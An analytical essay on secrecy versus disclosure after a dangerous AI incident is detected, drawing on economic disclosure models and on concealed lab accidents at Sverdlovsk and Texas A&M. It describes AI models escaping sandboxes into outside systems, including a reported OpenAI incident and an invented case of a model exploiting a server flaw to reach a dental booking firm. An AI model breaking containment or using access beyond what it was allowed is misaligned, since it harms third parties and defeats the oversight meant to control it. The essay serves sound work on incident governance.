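# Secrecy versus disclosure when a dangerous AI incident is first detected

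## Who can be told, and when, after an AI incident is detected

An AI developer that finds evidence of dangerous behaviour by one of its own models has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and how much. It usually has to start deciding before it knows what happened. The decision rests largely with the companies for now, because *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires a developer to report a model that has broken out of its controls. OpenAI faced this choice in July 2026, when its models got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident.

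A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who gets a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

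Before releasing a model, and often while still training it, the developer puts it through evaluation runs, in which staff give it set tasks to see what it can do and how it behaves. Some tasks are deliberately dangerous, such as breaking into computers, and testers may turn down the model's safeguards to see its full ability. They therefore run it in a sandbox, a computing environment with no open path to the company's other systems or the internet. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sandboxes restrict outgoing traffic by default.

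The choice between secrecy and disclosure may arise when an agent acts on outside systems without permission or when someone steals a model's weights. It may also arise before any harm occurs, when testers discover that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Not everyone would call that discovery an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether harm must already have occurred. The public AI Incident Database includes near-harm, but the OECD's definition does not. The legal definitions are narrow enough that the Institute for Law & AI thinks it unclear whether the July intrusion met every element of California's.

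### An invented case

On a Friday evening a developer starts an evaluation run to measure how well a new model finds software flaws. The sandbox has one opening, a server for downloading code libraries, which runs on a program made by a small software company. On Monday morning an engineer reading the logs sees that the model found a flaw in that program, used it to reach the open internet, and logged in to a machine at a firm that books appointments for dental clinics. Six hours of the logs are missing. The engineer cannot tell whether the model copied patient records, or whether forty other runs that weekend did the same thing.

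First detection happens on Monday morning, when someone in the organisation has evidence that a dangerous event may have occurred but nobody yet knows its cause or extent. Each party's notification lag is the time from first detection until that party first hears about the event. The two days before Monday are counted separately because they reflect how well the developer was monitoring rather than how willing it was to disclose.

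The developer could choose quiet containment, which means stopping the runs, fixing the sandbox, and telling no one outside the company except those whose help the repair needs. It could go straight to public disclosure and issue a statement to everyone. It could also send private notifications, for example by phoning the booking firm in the morning, writing to the software company that afternoon, and briefing a government agency on Tuesday, while publishing nothing for a month. A developer that does this is open with some people and secretive with others on the same day, so "secrecy or openness?" describes its decision poorly.

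### The possible audiences

The engineer's message goes first to the internal responders, who can halt the other runs, cancel stolen passwords and save the remaining logs. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts saving evidence ahead of trying to explain it, because a convenient explanation can become the official one. This first group may already include outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists outside lawyers, forensic consultants and security contractors among those who may help. Telling these people has few drawbacks, though any of them could leak the information, and early guesses that are written down may turn up in a lawsuit. The weakness of telling only this group is that the people with the best access to the evidence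 work for the company it could hurt most.

The victim, here the booking firm, can take the machine offline, change its passwords and warn the clinics. It also has its own logs, which may cover the six hours missing from the developer's. But it may sue or go to the press, and if the engineer has misread an address, the developer will have frightened an unaffected firm.

Only the vendor, the company whose software has the flaw, can properly repair it for everyone who uses the program, so people who find security flaws customarily tell the vendor first and in private. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) follows this practice for flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' products. The report to the vendor typically gives the affected versions and, where possible, the steps that reproduce the flaw. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. Such a wait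 is an embargo, an agreed period in which those who know of a danger keep it from the public while someone prepares a repair.

Telling a vendor is risky because a report detailed enough to help fix the flaw could also help someone exploit it if the report leaked. Researchers call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information. The vendor also may not respond. OpenAI's policy allows publication without consent in that case, or when there is credible evidence that someone is actively exploiting the flaw. The policy leaves open whether a break-in by a developer's own agent, as in the invented case, counts as active exploitation.

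Other developers may be running the same download server in their own sandboxes. With a short description of the flaw, they could search their logs the same day. Some of them could be told through an existing channel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which recipients may use only for safety and security. The pilot covered six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), so a smaller developer with the same server might not be told. The six companies are also competitors, and a candid account of the incident could reveal how an unreleased model performs or how its maker tests it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, identifies fear of exposing company secrets as a cause of under-reporting.

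Unlike companies, government officials can warn other possible targets, contact foreign governments, and notice when two developers have reported the same problem. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify an agency of incidents and that the agency then take part in the response. Government involvement matters most when testing reveals a dangerous capability, because there is no victim to warn and no vendor who could write a patch. For such cases, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records commitments by Anthropic and Google DeepMind to inform the authorities when a model crosses certain danger thresholds. A developer that reports risks a penalty or an order it dislikes. It may also get no help in return because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, an office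 that can receive reports may not have anyone able to act on them.

In most plans, the public is told last. A public statement would let dental patients watch for fraud, customers reconsider what access they give their own agents, and researchers and legislators ask questions that nobody inside thought of. It would also reach victims whom the developer has failed to identify, which no private message can do. There may be several such victims if some of the forty other runs got out too. But attackers would also see the statement, and the developer can tell more people later but cannot take a public statement back.

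### When to tell, how much to say, and whether to wait for certainty

Someone who says "it is too early to go public" may mean that the flaw has not been fixed, that the details are dangerous, or that the facts are unclear. Each of these worries has a different remedy, but arguments about disclosure often treat them as a single question.

Timing depends on the audience. The booking firm needs to hear within hours because its passwords are exposed, while a researcher studying how agents misbehave loses little by waiting a month. In September 2026, OpenAI set itself publication deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving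 third parties, will take longer. There can be good reasons for this, such as a vendor's unfinished patch, but the public will tend to wait longest for cases involving outsiders. A publication deadline also doesn't by itself ensure that anyone contacts the victim.

The amount of detail can vary between audiences on the same day. When Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models misusing real websites, including government ones, it left the organisations unnamed and omitted details that might expose their weaknesses, partly at the organisations' request. The company had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar approach in general, with a redacted report for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted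 evaluators. However, the developer decides what to redact, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a cut protects a victim or the company. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that whoever withholds something should name the specific risk that justifies it and accept a later review.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* also raises a privacy problem. It suggests that standard reports avoid narrative and use broad categories, each containing enough reports that no single case stands out. An investigator trying to work out how the agent got through the download server would learn very little from such a form, and the paper describes this as a deliberate trade-off for privacy.

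The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, but the warning is fair, because on Monday the engineer does not know the cause and a confident statement would be a guess. The objection has much less force against a preliminary notice, which the developer sends before finishing its investigation and which states what it does not yet know. A notice to the booking firm might read, "Our software logged in to this machine at 2:10 on Saturday morning. We do not know whether it copied anything. Please change these passwords now." The firm can act on that without knowing the cause. For longer reports, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* asks developers to separate what they observed from what they infer, and to list the missing evidence.

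A preliminary notice can still be wrong, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the first alarm. That matters more for a press release than for a call to one firm. OpenAI's September framework allows for initial notices, and Fischer and Presta report that the company has apologised for once waiting until it had finished an internal investigation before sharing what it had.

### The case for quiet containment

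Until the software company fixes the flaw, everyone who uses its program is exposed, and criminals would learn from an announcement where to look. Even a vague announcement might be enough, since knowing that a particular kind of program has a flaw narrows the search considerably. Keeping the flaw secret for a few weeks gives the company time to write a patch and its customers time to install it.

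Early evidence is also often wrong. A strange login may turn out to come from a forgotten test account. A developer that announced every alarming log entry would publish many false alarms, and readers would learn to ignore its announcements. The Frontier Model Forum similarly complains that reporting rules with very broad definitions can produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to spot.

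Developers also depend on their staff to report problems, because automated monitors miss many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Staff need to raise concerns early, on thin evidence, and sometimes about their own mistakes. Fewer would do so if any concern they raised could lead to a headline or a lawsuit. Rules against punishing staff who speak up, like the ban on retaliation in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), address part of this fear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems accept anonymous or confidential reports for the same reason.

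It is debatable how far the argument about staff supports silence towards outsiders. *Beyond Predictable Paths* offers European aviation rules as a model. These rules legally require reporting, but they also shield reporters from punishment and remove names. This protects the person while still letting news of the event out. A defender of quiet containment can reply that colleagues in a small team will know at once whose run it was, even without a name.

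### The case for disclosure

The booking firm cannot change a password that it does not know is stolen. Until the developer tells them, the firm and its patients bear a risk that somebody else created and that they have had no chance to reduce. This is the plainest argument for disclosure, and it applies most strongly to victims.

Outsiders also know things the developer does not. The vendor understands its own code, the booking firm has its logs, and another developer may have seen the same trick a month ago and dismissed it as a glitch. Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across developers, cloud providers and the companies that build on their models. If one developer fixes a fault without telling anyone, every other sandbox with the same download server remains vulnerable.

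Secrecy puts trust at risk because secrets of this sort are hard to keep. Employees talk, and users notice when a model becomes unavailable. If the booking firm finds the login and traces it to the developer, the developer will have to explain both the break-in and its silence. Silence also leaves the developer as the only judge of its own conduct. Independent investigators with access to the records can check a company's account of what its model did, but only if someone outside the company knows about the incident.

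Much of the disagreement depends on facts that nobody at the developer has on Monday morning. If criminals already know about the flaw, keeping it secret hides nothing from them and leaves the program's other users unwarned. If they don't, and the vendor can finish a patch by Thursday, waiting three days to disclose the flaw might protect many people from break-ins. The booking firm's technicians may also have spotted the login on Saturday, in which case the developer has less time to decide than it thinks.

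## What economic models predict about silence and disclosure

Economists have long studied when a firm will volunteer bad news about itself. Their models mostly concern goods, shares, pollution and software, but an AI developer has to weigh the same factors. The case of the booking firm, with a few invented numbers, illustrates them.

Suppose the developer has a 0.90 chance of containing the event alone, and a 0.97 chance if it tells outsiders who can help. A failure would do 1,000 units of harm to society. If the developer tells outsiders, it would lose 20 units through lost customers, legal fees and staff time. Outside help lowers the chance of failure by 0.07, which reduces expected harm by 70 units (0.07 × 1,000). Subtracting the developer's loss leaves a net benefit to society of 50 units.

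The developer gains less from disclosure. Suppose lawsuits and lost business would make it bear a fifth of any harm, while the clinics, their patients and others bear the rest. Its share of the 70 is 14, less than the 20 that disclosure would cost it. A self-interested developer therefore stays silent, even if it judges the danger perfectly.

The developer's decision can change if the secret might get out. If a silent developer has a 0.5 chance of exposure and would lose 30 if exposed, silence carries an expected loss of 15. Disclosure then gains the developer 29 (14 + 15), which is more than the 20 it loses by disclosing, so it discloses. With the other numbers held fixed, it discloses whenever the chance of exposure is above 0.2. The decision therefore depends heavily on what puts pressure on a silent firm, and the easiest kind of pressure to apply would be suspicion.

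### When outsiders read silence as bad news

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller whose closed boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may label a box vaguely but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects this, so he prints the true number, even when it is low. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal any data about a product but cannot misreport it.

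Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then does better by revealing their grades too, which lowers the silent students' average to 2.45, and the process continues down to the bottom of the class.

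Something similar could happen among AI developers without a law requiring disclosure. If customers knew that every developer held an audited count of its models' sandbox escapes, the developer with the fewest would publish its count. The developer with the next fewest would then publish too, so that customers wouldn't take it for one of the worst.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Outsiders must know that the firm has the news, be able to check what it tells them, and be suspicious enough to assume the worst. In Grossman's example, they can check by opening the box and counting. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". To verify the same claim from an AI developer, an outsider would need something close to full access to its logs.

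Full disclosure also requires that disclosing cost nothing. Smith covers later models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which disclosure is costly. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs 20. The formula in the slides then implies that every firm worth less than 40 stays silent. Investors value each silent firm at 20, the average for the group, while a firm worth 39 would be left with only 19 if it paid to prove its worth.

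### When outsiders cannot tell whether there is any news

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Later models adopted one of his explanations, that a manager may have no news and be unable to prove that convincingly.

Investors then cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news, so they put one price on all silent firms. The uninformed firms are ordinary on average, which raises that price, so a manager with bad news does better by staying silent than by disclosing it. Managers therefore disclose only news above some threshold. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed this argument and also found that disclosure is only partial.

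The threshold depends on how often managers really are uninformed. If p is the chance that a manager is uninformed, T is the threshold, and firms' values are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, the condition Smith derives becomes p(50 − T) = (1 − p)T²/200. If one manager in ten is uninformed, the informed ones hide any value below about 24. If half are uninformed, the threshold rises to about 41, and at nine in ten it is about 49. It never reaches 50, because a firm with better-than-average news always gains by revealing it.

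Outsiders usually can't see that an AI incident has happened, such as an agent getting out of a sandbox over the weekend, whereas customers can see that a box of apples exists. Suppose a developer has something to report in one week out of twenty and always hides it. There would still be nothing to report in nineteen out of twenty silent weeks, so a sensible outsider would barely react to silence. The developer might also have missed the incident, and an honest "we found nothing" is hard to prove.

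After a leak, outsiders know that there is news to disclose. Jung and Kwon model a case in which investors learn of bad news independently. If management then releases information showing that matters are less bad than investors feared, they can infer that management had been withholding it. Similarly, a developer that responds to a leak within an hour with a detailed, reassuring account may reveal how long it has known about the incident.

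### Charging less to those who report themselves

If suspicion is too weak to make firms disclose, the state can add a penalty. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed how to set that penalty so that offenders report themselves but offences become no more attractive.

Suppose an authority examines one firm in ten and fines a firm 500 if it finds that the firm caused harm. A firm that causes harm then faces an expected fine of 50, and goes ahead only if it would gain at least that much. Now suppose any firm that reports itself pays a guaranteed fine of 50, or slightly less. Firms that caused harm will report, because reporting costs them no more than risking an examination. The expected fine hardly changes, so about the same number of firms cause harm, but the authority no longer has to examine those that reported. If 200 of 1,000 firms caused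 harm and reported it, the authority examines one in ten of the other 800, which is 80 firms instead of 100.

The argument also applies to accidental harm. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that takes precautions against leaking a pollutant and reports the leaks that happen anyway, which is fairly similar to a developer using a sandbox. They mention only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help people limit the damage, but this may be the main benefit of reporting an AI incident.

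In their paper, the reduction in the penalty should also depend on timing. It should be large if someone confesses when the police have little evidence, since the police would probably not have caught them, and small if the evidence is already strong. By this reasoning, a developer that sends a preliminary notice before anyone else suspects anything would deserve a much bigger reduction than one that calls the regulator after a journalist has called the developer.

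The scheme stops working if the chance of getting caught is close to zero, because the fine for reporting must then be close to zero too. The authority can also reduce only its own fine, and it cannot make customers stay. If the chance of exposure in the opening example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, silence would have an expected cost of only 3, while telling would still cost the developer 20, even if every regulator promised full forgiveness. Somebody would have to make exposure more likely or reduce the cost of telling in some other way.

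Kaplow and Shavell think that discounts in practice are often too small. They add that some people underestimate the penalty or do not realise what they have done, while others know they are unlikely to be caught. All of these could apply to an AI developer in the first days after an incident.

### Deadlines and the speed of repair

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) addresses the narrower question of how long a software vendor should have to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. In the model, a planner acting for the public sets this protected period, and the vendor chooses when to release the patch. A vendor left to itself tends to patch later than is best for society, but a shorter protected period can make it release the patch sooner.

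Another example with invented numbers shows why. While the flaw is secret, users lose 10 a week to the few attackers who find it anyway, and this rises to 100 a week if the flaw is published before it is patched. The vendor bears a fifth of these losses, and finishing the patch a week sooner would cost it 8 in overtime. While the flaw is secret, finishing a week sooner would save the vendor only 2, so it doesn't hurry, although users would save 10. With a publication deadline, each week of delay past the deadline would cost the vendor 20, so it pays for the overtime and finishes on time.

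The threat of publication helps only if the vendor can respond to it. If the vendor couldn't finish the patch by the deadline even with overtime, publication exposes users to losses of 100 a week without speeding up the patch. The planner therefore needs to know roughly how fast the vendor could work at full effort. Arora, Telang and Xu note that the length of the period before publication affects the quality of the patch as well as its speed.

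The economic model fits some AI incidents much better than others. In the invented case, the developer can give the maker of the download server a deadline, just as an outside security researcher would. But when the fault lies in the developer's own model or sandbox, the developer both knows the secret and has to do the repair, and no outsider is imposing a deadline. A statutory deadline could fill that gap, provided that someone at the developer discloses when the period began. It is also unclear what would count as a patch for a model that has learned to work around restrictions.

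AI may be weakening the idea of a protected period. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release AI models that help both attackers and defenders, argues that defenders are losing the protection that the timing of disclosure once gave them. On this view, their only remaining head start is the time when they have the newest model and attackers are still a generation behind. If that is right, a planner can grant less secrecy, and slow repairs do more harm.

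### When publication does harm of its own

So far, disclosure has cost the developer something but harmed nobody else. Now suppose there is also an information hazard, because attackers who copy the break-in from a detailed public account would do an expected 60 of harm. The developer could instead tell only the vendor, the booking firm and a few other developers. It would get less help this way, so the chance of containment would rise to 0.95 instead of 0.97. The private calls would cost it 5, and a one-in-ten chance that the details leak would add 6 of expected harm.

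| Choice | Harm avoided | Harm from copied attacks | Cost to the developer | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet containment without outside help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private notification | 50 | 6 | 5 | 39 |
| Public disclosure in full detail | 70 | 60 | 20 | −10 |

Private notification is clearly the best option here, and full publication is worse than saying nothing. Without the information hazard, publication would be better, worth 50 compared with 45 for private notification. The two are equal when the hazard is about 5.6, so even a modest danger of imitation favours private notification.

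Making the calls is also in the developer's own interest. It would gain a fifth of the harm avoided and bear a fifth of the harm from a leak. After subtracting 5 for the calls, it would come out 3.8 ahead, so it would make the calls even if there were no threat of exposure.

The developer could do better for society by sending the details privately and publishing a short statement without them. If doing both brought the full 70 of help, with the same 6 of leak risk and the full 20 in cost, society would gain 44. But the developer would lose about 7 unless silence carried some risk of exposure. Developers might therefore contact the vendor willingly but delay the public statement.

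How dangerous disclosure is depends on what attackers could find out anyway. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor that discloses a flaw by releasing an update, users who decide whether the update is worth the trouble of installing, and a hacker who looks for ways in. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, the announcement gives the hacker valuable information. Capable AI models presumably make searching easier, which would weaken the case for keeping flaws secret but also leave less time to fix them.

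### Where the numbers would come from

The 0.90 chance of containment is a guess made on Monday morning by the people who built the sandbox that has just failed. Suppose the true figure is 0.70 and outside help would raise it to 0.85. Disclosure would then be worth 150 to society and 30 to the developer, so the developer would disclose even without any threat of exposure. A team that is too confident in its own repair will therefore undervalue help. The developer could also overestimate the value of help. If help would raise the chance only from 0.90 to 0.91, disclosure would prevent 10 of harm and cost 20, and the developer would be right to keep quiet.

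The cost of failure is even harder to estimate, and the developer's share of it shrinks as the disaster grows. Kaplow and Shavell cap their penalty at what the offender owns, because nobody can collect more than that. Suppose a failure would cost society 10,000 and the developer could lose at most 200 before going bankrupt. Disclosure would now be worth 700 to society but still only 14 to the developer. The developer's self-interest therefore becomes a less reliable motive for disclosure as the possible harm grows, which is a problem because the worst outcomes are the main reason to worry about AI incidents.

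The simple models treat disclosure as a single choice, so they leave out the value of waiting for better estimates and the harm the booking firm may suffer in the meantime. Smith lists an extension by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer in which a firm may gain by delaying disclosure when it expects a public announcement soon.

### Who inside the firm is deciding

The models also treat the developer as one person with one set of interests, but people within a firm may want different things. The engineer who reads the logs may fear for her job, the head of safety may want the incident on record, and an executive who is raising money may want to avoid bad news for now. The firm might gain 9 by disclosing, as in the opening example, while the person with the authority to disclose loses by it.

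Angelucci and Han, in work on corporate crime, find that the law tends to offer leniency when the company itself reports. Schemes for corporate reporting reduce the company's penalty and often shield the employees involved. Schemes for employees who report are rare and do not treat the company's penalty in any systematic way. An engineer deciding whether to go to a regulator on her own would therefore find it hard to predict how her report would affect her employer.

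Divided motives can also lead to more openness than the theory predicts. Managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that the standard disclosure models cannot explain how often managers forecast it. Those models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but some may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they delay. The prediction of silence in the opening example also calls for caution, because the 20 and the 30 leave out anything the staff care about, such as keeping strangers from getting hurt.

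### How penalties can discourage looking

In a working paper, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) found that heavier penalties for withholding bad news reduce disclosure over a wide range of cases. In this model, a seller caught withholding bad news must compensate the buyers who overpaid. Because buyers expect they might be compensated, they pay a silent seller more than they otherwise would, which makes silence more attractive. The result reverses only when the expected damages exceed the overpayment.

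This applies most naturally to investors who could sue a developer for hiding an incident before they bought its shares. A fine paid to the state would not raise the share price, and neither would compensation to dental patients, who bought nothing from the developer.

A more worrying problem for AI incidents is that a developer may choose not to look for them, since a firm can conceal only what it has found. In the opening example, a developer that looks for incidents and discloses them bears 6 of the remaining harm and pays 20, a total of 26. If it looks and hides what it finds, it bears 20 of the harm and 15 in expected losses from exposure, a total of 35. It could also keep sparse logs and never read them. If routine shutdowns would end the event anyway with a chance of 0.88, and the public forgives honest ignorance, the developer then bears 24, less than under either other course. The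 expected harm to society is 120, compared with 30 if the developer had looked and disclosed.

Raising the penalty for hiding tenfold, from 30 to 300, doesn't change the developer's choice, because it was not going to hide anything. It still loses 26 if it reads its logs and discloses what it finds, and 24 if it doesn't look. Reducing the loss from disclosure works better. If that loss falls from 20 to 10, the developer starts reading its logs, because looking and disclosing now loses it only 16.

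These numbers are close. If unwatched events ended safely less than 87% of the time, the developer would choose to look. The temptation not to look is therefore strongest with near misses, which usually come to nothing and are also the events a developer could learn from with the least harm.

There is some evidence that firms behave similarly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that in cyber insurance, fear of liability already leads firms to bury the findings of forensic investigations so as not to create evidence of negligence. It finds no reason to expect AI to be different. Burying findings differs from declining to investigate, but the motive is the same, and a firm that expects to bury the findings has little reason to pay for an investigation. The proposal recommends disclosure mandates, clearer liability and an easy way to submit anonymised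 reports voluntarily.

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme does not solve this problem on its own, because the firms in their basic model always know what they have done. A regulator would also have to require developers to keep good logs and read them, and penalize those who don't. In the example, any penalty above 2 would be enough. The penalty is harder to enforce than to set, because someone has to distinguish neglect from bad luck. The six hours missing from the engineer's logs could be due to a technical fault, an attempt to save on storage, or someone's wish to avoid having a record.

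## Concealed and late-reported laboratory accidents

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have faced the same choice as AI developers for decades: whether to disclose an accident or keep it secret. They keep something harmful behind barriers, much as a developer keeps a model in a sandbox, and when a barrier fails, their own staff are usually the first who could notice. A few of these failures left enough evidence to show who knew, whom they didn't tell, and the consequences of their silence. One happened in a Soviet city in 1979 and another at a Texas university in 2006. Two more came to light in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

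When a laboratory conceals an accident, only the harm that an earlier or more accurate warning would have prevented counts against secrecy. Some of the deaths that follow might have happened even if everyone had reported the accident honestly.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, and most recover, but breathing in the spores, the bacterium's tough dormant form, is far more dangerous. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to spores that escaped on 2 April from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

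The toll is still uncertain. Meselson and colleagues listed 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Soviet physicians had earlier reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the deaths at about 105.

It is also unclear who knew about the escape on the day it happened. *Epidemiological indicators* attributes the escape to a clogged exhaust filter that staff removed and did not replace, so that machines ran for several hours without it. If that is right, whoever noticed the missing filter had good reason to raise an alarm. But officials from the facility later told the Russian press that they knew of no escape, and Meselson and colleagues could not establish its cause, so the date of first detection at the compound is unknown.

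The city's doctors had to identify the disease themselves. Patients went to their local hospitals until 11 April, when laboratory tests confirmed anthrax. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to the dates Meselson and colleagues collected. From 12 April, ambulances took most suspected cases to a single hospital with separate areas for screening and intensive care.

The authorities did not hide the disease itself. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave antibiotics to their households and disinfected their kitchens. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat, and police at checkpoints burned any they found. From the middle of April, clinics offered a vaccine to healthy adults aged 18 to 55 in the district where most patients lived. About 80% of the 59,000 eligible people took at least one dose. Fire brigades also washed buildings and trees. This was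 an odd precaution against bad meat, so someone in charge may have suspected that the disease had spread through the air.

The public knew there was anthrax but wrongly believed it came from meat, so some of the help probably went to the wrong people. Those who had breathed the same air as a patient were mostly neighbours and workmates, rather than the family who had shared the patient's food. A worker at one ceramics factory downwind of the compound might reasonably have felt safe after throwing out all the meat at home, but 18 of the factory's about 1,500 daytime employees appear on the list of cases.

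A truthful account on 12 April could have led doctors to offer antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind. Spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, so many of these people still had time. In the case list, at least 27 of the people who died had their first symptoms on or after 12 April. That is a rough upper limit on the lives a truthful account could have saved, and the real number would have been lower. About 7,000 people lived in the most affected area, and they would have needed to take the drugs for weeks. A warning from the compound on 2 April could have helped more people, because the first recorded illness began two days later. Nobody has documented whether anyone there knew enough to give one.

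### How the truth about Sverdlovsk came out

Reports of the outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980, and US agencies concluded that victims had inhaled spores from the military site. Soviet journals published the meat explanation the same year. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak presented that explanation at meetings in the United States, with a breakdown of cases by type. Several of the scientists who later disproved it attended and found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

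The false explanation was reasonable to believe at the time, because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. The people offering that explanation also controlled almost all the evidence that could have contradicted it. Local medical officials later told Meselson and colleagues that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records.

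The confiscation did not remove all the evidence. Pathologists kept notes on 42 autopsies they had carried out during the outbreak, along with tissue specimens, and in 1993 they published evidence that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* reports that scientists have since recovered the bacterium's DNA from the tissue. The KGB had also kept some records, which the Russian government later used to list 68 dead so that it could compensate their families. That list became one of the main sources for the investigation.

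In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details. The chairman of a committee that Yeltsin had set up then expressed doubt that the infection had come from the military site, so the cause was still disputed thirteen years after the event.

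The scientists settled the question by finding out where the victims had been. On visits in 1992 and 1993, they interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and nine survivors or their relatives, and checked names against gravestones and hospital lists. They then mapped where each patient had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, they placed 60 in a strip about four kilometres long, running from the compound to the southern edge of the city.

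Some patients who neither lived nor normally worked in the affected area helped to date the release. Five of them had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside the strip. The classes began on 2 April and the reservists went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day that week. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team calculated that a cloud released at the compound would have spread in that wind in a long, narrow shape like the one on the map. They estimated that the released spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram in total.

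This reconstruction used evidence that the people hiding the accident did not control or had overlooked, such as graves, wind records and widows' memories. An AI incident would leave less evidence of this kind. Outsiders may have some logs, but the developer controls the record of what a model did inside the developer's systems. If somebody deletes that record, investigators may have no independent source comparable to the airport's weather archive.

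### Texas A&M, 2006–07

The United States regulates certain germs and toxins, called "select agents", because they could severely harm public health and safety. Laboratories that work with them must report accidents to the CDC. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University was infected with one select agent, the bacterium *Brucella*, while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne germs, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. Ross's *Student Gets Brucella During Bioweapons Experiment* says the worker was seriously ill for several months but recovered. In April 2006 three other researchers tested positive for exposure to Q fever, which is caused by another select agent, the Dallas Morning News (2007) reported. The university did not report either case to the CDC at the time.

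CDC inspectors visited the laboratory in 2006 while the first affected employee was at home sick, but Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* says that nobody at the university mentioned the case. Over three years the inspectors found many other faults there, including poorly secured germs and unauthorised staff with access to them. Inspectors can see problems such as an unlocked door, but they have little chance of detecting an infection from weeks earlier unless someone tells them about it.

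The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, uncovered the incidents by requesting documents under the Texas public information law. The documents showed that Texas A&M officials had learned of the *Brucella* infection and failed to report it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The university reported the infection in April 2007, a year after confirming the worker's illness. The Q fever results became public in June. The group complained in its release, *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)*, that its requests went back to October 2006.

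Texas A&M said that its health policy at the time did not require it to report researchers who had come into contact with Q fever without falling ill, which could have been an honest misreading of the federal rule. But it gave no reason for its delay in reporting *Brucella*, as Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* noted, even though its eventual report indicated that it should have reported it immediately.

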